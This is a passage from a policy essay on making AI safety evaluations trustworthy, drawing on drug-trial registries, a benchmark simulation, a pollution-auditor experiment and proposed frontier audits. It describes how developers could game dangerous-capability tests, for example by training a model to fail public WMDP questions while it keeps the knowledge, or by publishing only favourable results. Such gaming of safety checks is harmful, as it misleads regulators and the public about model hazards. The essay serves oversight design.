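|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results posted in the registry | 10% | 100% |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
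| Of these, never published | 10 | 0 |
| Of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

Before the act applied, 17 of the 29 disappointing trials went unpublished or were published in a misleading form. Afterwards, only one of six did, though six trials are too few to prove an improvement. The share of trials with disappointing results also fell, from 29% to 15%. This could be chance, but it could also be because companies stopped running some trials they thought might go badly.

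These companies were seeking a regulator's approval, so they had an unusually good reason to comply. Compliance looks worse elsewhere. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* found posted results for only about 30% of 243 registered studies, though the act did not cover all of them. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion. Some researchers had left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid having to report results.

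Registration also did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, which means publishing a different measure of success from the one they had registered. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials. Researchers had not registered four of these, had registered 92 only after finishing them, and had given no clear primary outcome for another 74. In 130 of the remaining 389 trials, they changed at least one primary outcome before publication. Researchers had therefore registered a clear primary outcome in advance and kept to it in only 259 of the 559 trials (46%).

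Other reviews give similar figures. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* covers 27 studies of the problem, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes research on stroke trials in which omitted outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones. This pattern suggests researchers were often switching to outcomes with more favourable results.

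Leading journals did not prevent misreporting either. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, followed trials in five prominent medical journals and sent correction letters about the misreported ones. Across 67 trials, the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in high-impact journals with their registry entries and found that the results differed in some respect for 74% of them.

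Counting those 354 missing outcomes required a record of the original plan. With a system card, outsiders have no plan to compare with the results. A registry for AI tests would let outsiders measure selective reporting and name the companies responsible, though it would probably not end the practice.

AI tests are easier to hide than drug trials. A secret drug trial would require patients, doctors and an ethics committee to keep quiet, whereas a developer can run the WMDP benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and register the test the next day. An outside body could prevent this by releasing the final questions only after the developer had registered. Auditors could also check the registry against the developer's testing logs.

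Developers test their models constantly during training, and a registry of every quick check would be unreadable. A law could cover only the tests on which a developer bases a safety claim, much as FDAAA exempts phase 1 trials. The developer could then label an unfavourable result exploratory, so the law should at least require it to disclose how many exploratory runs it made of each registered test. The law would also need to reject vague entries such as "biological evaluations". Because a duty to publish everything makes strong tests less attractive to developers, a registry would work best alongside a minimum standard for which tests count.

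### Private and changing questions

Keeping test questions private, or replacing them regularly, makes it harder for developers to train a model for them. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this mainly guards against developers training a model to fail the public questions while leaving related knowledge intact.

Dave and colleagues at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia studied private test sets in a simulation with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of users. In the main version, language models play the developers, regulator and funders, while the users and media follow fixed rules. Over 40 simulated months, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and users switch between models.

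Each simulated model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Each benchmark and each group of users weights these abilities differently. The score–satisfaction gap is a model's published score minus how well it serves the users whose needs most resemble what the benchmark measures. A positive gap means that the score overstates how well the model serves those users.

When Dave and colleagues changed all the benchmarks from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13. It widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and did so in all ten runs. They assumed that private questions weight the abilities somewhat differently from public ones. If $\mathbf{c}$ lists a model's abilities and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, its score changes by

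$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\left(\mathbf{w}_{\text{private}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{public}}\right)$$

Suppose a model has a knowledge level of 0.6 and a reasoning level of 0.8. If the public clinical questions weight knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores 0.67 on them. If the private questions weight the two equally, it scores 0.70 on those, although it is no better at medicine. With user satisfaction at 0.62, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.05 to 0.08.

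Dave and colleagues call the simulation a "hypothesis generator" and say it does not predict any real market. They set the benchmark weights by hand. In a version where fixed rules also governed the developers, the clinical and legal gaps never widened when the starting benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge. More than 90% of the effect in that version came from the new scoring weights, and very little came from changes in what developers trained. The widening therefore follows almost arithmetically from the assumption about weights.

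The simulation also measures user satisfaction rather than danger, and leaves out developers' internal safety tests. Its hypothesis is still worth testing on real benchmarks. An evaluator who writes private questions should check that they measure the same abilities as the public ones before treating a score difference as evidence of contamination.

Readers cannot judge test questions that are kept secret. A developer that writes the secret questions still chooses the test, and outsiders have even less chance of spotting a weak one. Questions from an outside evaluator stop being secret once they reach a model on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such questions without permission. They also suggest that evaluators add canary strings, which could later reveal whether a model had trained on the questions.

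Replacing a test's questions reduces the damage from a leak but makes scores from different years harder to compare. An evaluator can keep some old questions to help compare scores across versions, though developers have had the longest time to learn those questions.

### Letting somebody else choose the test

Even if an independent auditor chooses the test, the developer may still choose the auditor. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. The state requires highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, and the plant normally picks and pays the auditor. In a two-year study of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to try a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

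About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the usual system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. Auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, and 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

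The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the firms had evidently been able to audit accurately before. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

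Gujarat already had rules that were supposed to keep auditors honest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Illinois's AI law bans fees that depend on the findings, among other safeguards, but developers still hire their own auditors, as do the companies in the White House accord. An auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again next year.

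Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with random checks. A legislature that copied only one change might therefore get much less of the benefit.

The experiment also doesn't address how auditors choose tests. Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants with standard equipment, so the reform only had to make them report what they found. An AI auditor also has to decide what to measure. If its pay depended on how closely a second team reproduced its figures, it would earn more by running the WMDP benchmark than by running a laboratory trial, because the trial's result depends more on chance.

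Honest audits might also change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of polluting plants in Gujarat. The regulator there could fine or close plants that exceeded the pollution limit, whereas the American state AI laws set no limit on how dangerous a model can be.

Brundage and colleagues set out a fuller system in their January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would choose the metrics and the criteria for success, and could widen an audit if they found something worrying. The costs below are the proposal's own rough estimates:

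| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, through an online interface, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal |
| 2 | Months | Partial access to models' internals, samples of testing logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice |
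| 3 | Several years | All models, data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4 | Continuous | As level 3, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception |

The second level would do the most to address convenient evaluations in the near future, because auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and could notice if it had published only the favourable results. At the first level, auditors would mostly accept the developer's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced.

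The proposal leaves open who should pay. Its options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. It also calls for an oversight body, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from it.

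Governments could also run the tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and the British and American institutes have found problems before a release that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. As a compromise, every large developer could pay into a common fund, which a public body would spend on tests it chooses, including laboratory trials that cover several companies' models.

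A developer could still influence the results by limiting evaluators' time and access, no matter who pays them. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access to future models also has a reason to soften its criticism. The law would therefore have to guarantee access as well as funding. The EU's AI Office can already obtain access to models, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

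### Protecting developers that report bad news

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose results could deter rigorous testing. They suggest a safe harbour that would shield a company from legal liability arising from what it reports. They also suggest letting the company send its most sensitive information only to the government, and removing its name from hazard reports shared with other developers and outside experts. To encourage participation, developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own.

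The earlier worked example can show when confidentiality would help. In that example, a model has a 20% chance of being hazardous, a test costs 2, a clean public report is worth 5 and learning about a hazard is worth 8. Suppose the law keeps good and bad results alike confidential, and let $R$ be what the developer still loses by reporting a hazard to the government. The strong test, which finds every hazard, and the weak one, which finds a tenth of them, are then worth

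$$0.2(8-R)-2=-0.4-0.2R \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02(8-R)-2=-1.84-0.02R$$

The developer prefers the strong test as long as $R$ is below 8. Both values are negative, so the law would still need to penalize not testing, but a penalty of 2 would be enough. If the developer could advertise clean results and keep only bad ones confidential, it would prefer the strong test only if $R$ were below 3, because the weak test is more likely to produce a result it can advertise. Confidentiality would therefore work better if it also covered clean results, though companies would presumably resist a ban on announcing that their models had passed.

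If reports are confidential, the public has to trust the government to understand the results and act on them. Outside researchers could not point out that a test was weak, and customers could not avoid a hazardous model. Kolt and colleagues accept that the agencies receiving the reports may lack the capacity to analyse them. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did their work on the paper there, and a frontier developer would benefit from these protections. Removing names may also achieve little, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one ran an evaluation.

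Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. A registry could also list the name and date of every test, so that outsiders would at least know a laboratory trial had taken place and could ask about the result.

A company could abuse a broad safe harbour by reporting a hazard, releasing the model anyway and claiming protection when someone got hurt. A narrower version would stop victims from using the report itself as evidence but leave the company liable for the harm. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit.

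They also want safe harbours for testers. An auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical report, and a researcher might lose access to a model for trying to make it misbehave. Testers would be protected only if they followed good practice, such as disclosing dangerous findings responsibly. This kind of safe harbour has less of a downside for the public, because it makes outside criticism easier. It also gives developers less reason to avoid strong tests, since outsiders may find the hazard anyway.

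### When the new rule becomes the target

Goodhart's law could also apply to any of these rules. In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and co-authors argue that all metrics decay under enough pressure to do well on them, and that better benchmarks only delay this. They want oversight bodies to watch for signs of decay, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores or gains on a benchmark that do not appear in real use. Narrower measures can decay too. After California replaced its disengagement counts, a self-driving car company could avoid some of the new hard-braking reports by having its cars brake slightly more gently.

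But some targets are much more expensive to fake than others. Suppose an honest test costs $C$, a convincing false report costs $F$, and the regulator catches a false report with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $L$. Considering only the money, a developer gains by cheating if

$$C>F+pL$$

Suppose a laboratory trial costs $1.9 million and a false report costs $100,000 to prepare. If the regulator checks one report in five, as in Gujarat, and always recognises a false one, the penalty has to be at least $9 million to remove the incentive to cheat. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A large company might lose far more than $9 million in business if the public found out, so the fine need not be the only deterrent, but somebody has to carry out the checks.

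How hard a result is to fake also depends on the test. A developer can train a model to fail WMDP's public questions without removing much of what it knows. To get the same result from a laboratory trial run by outsiders, the developer would need a model that failed to help novices with whatever they asked over eight weeks. Such a model would probably be less useful to paying biologists, which would give the developer a reason not to cheat. If the developer sold it anyway, the reassuring result would be largely accurate. An auditor would still have to confirm that the model on sale was the one the novices had used.
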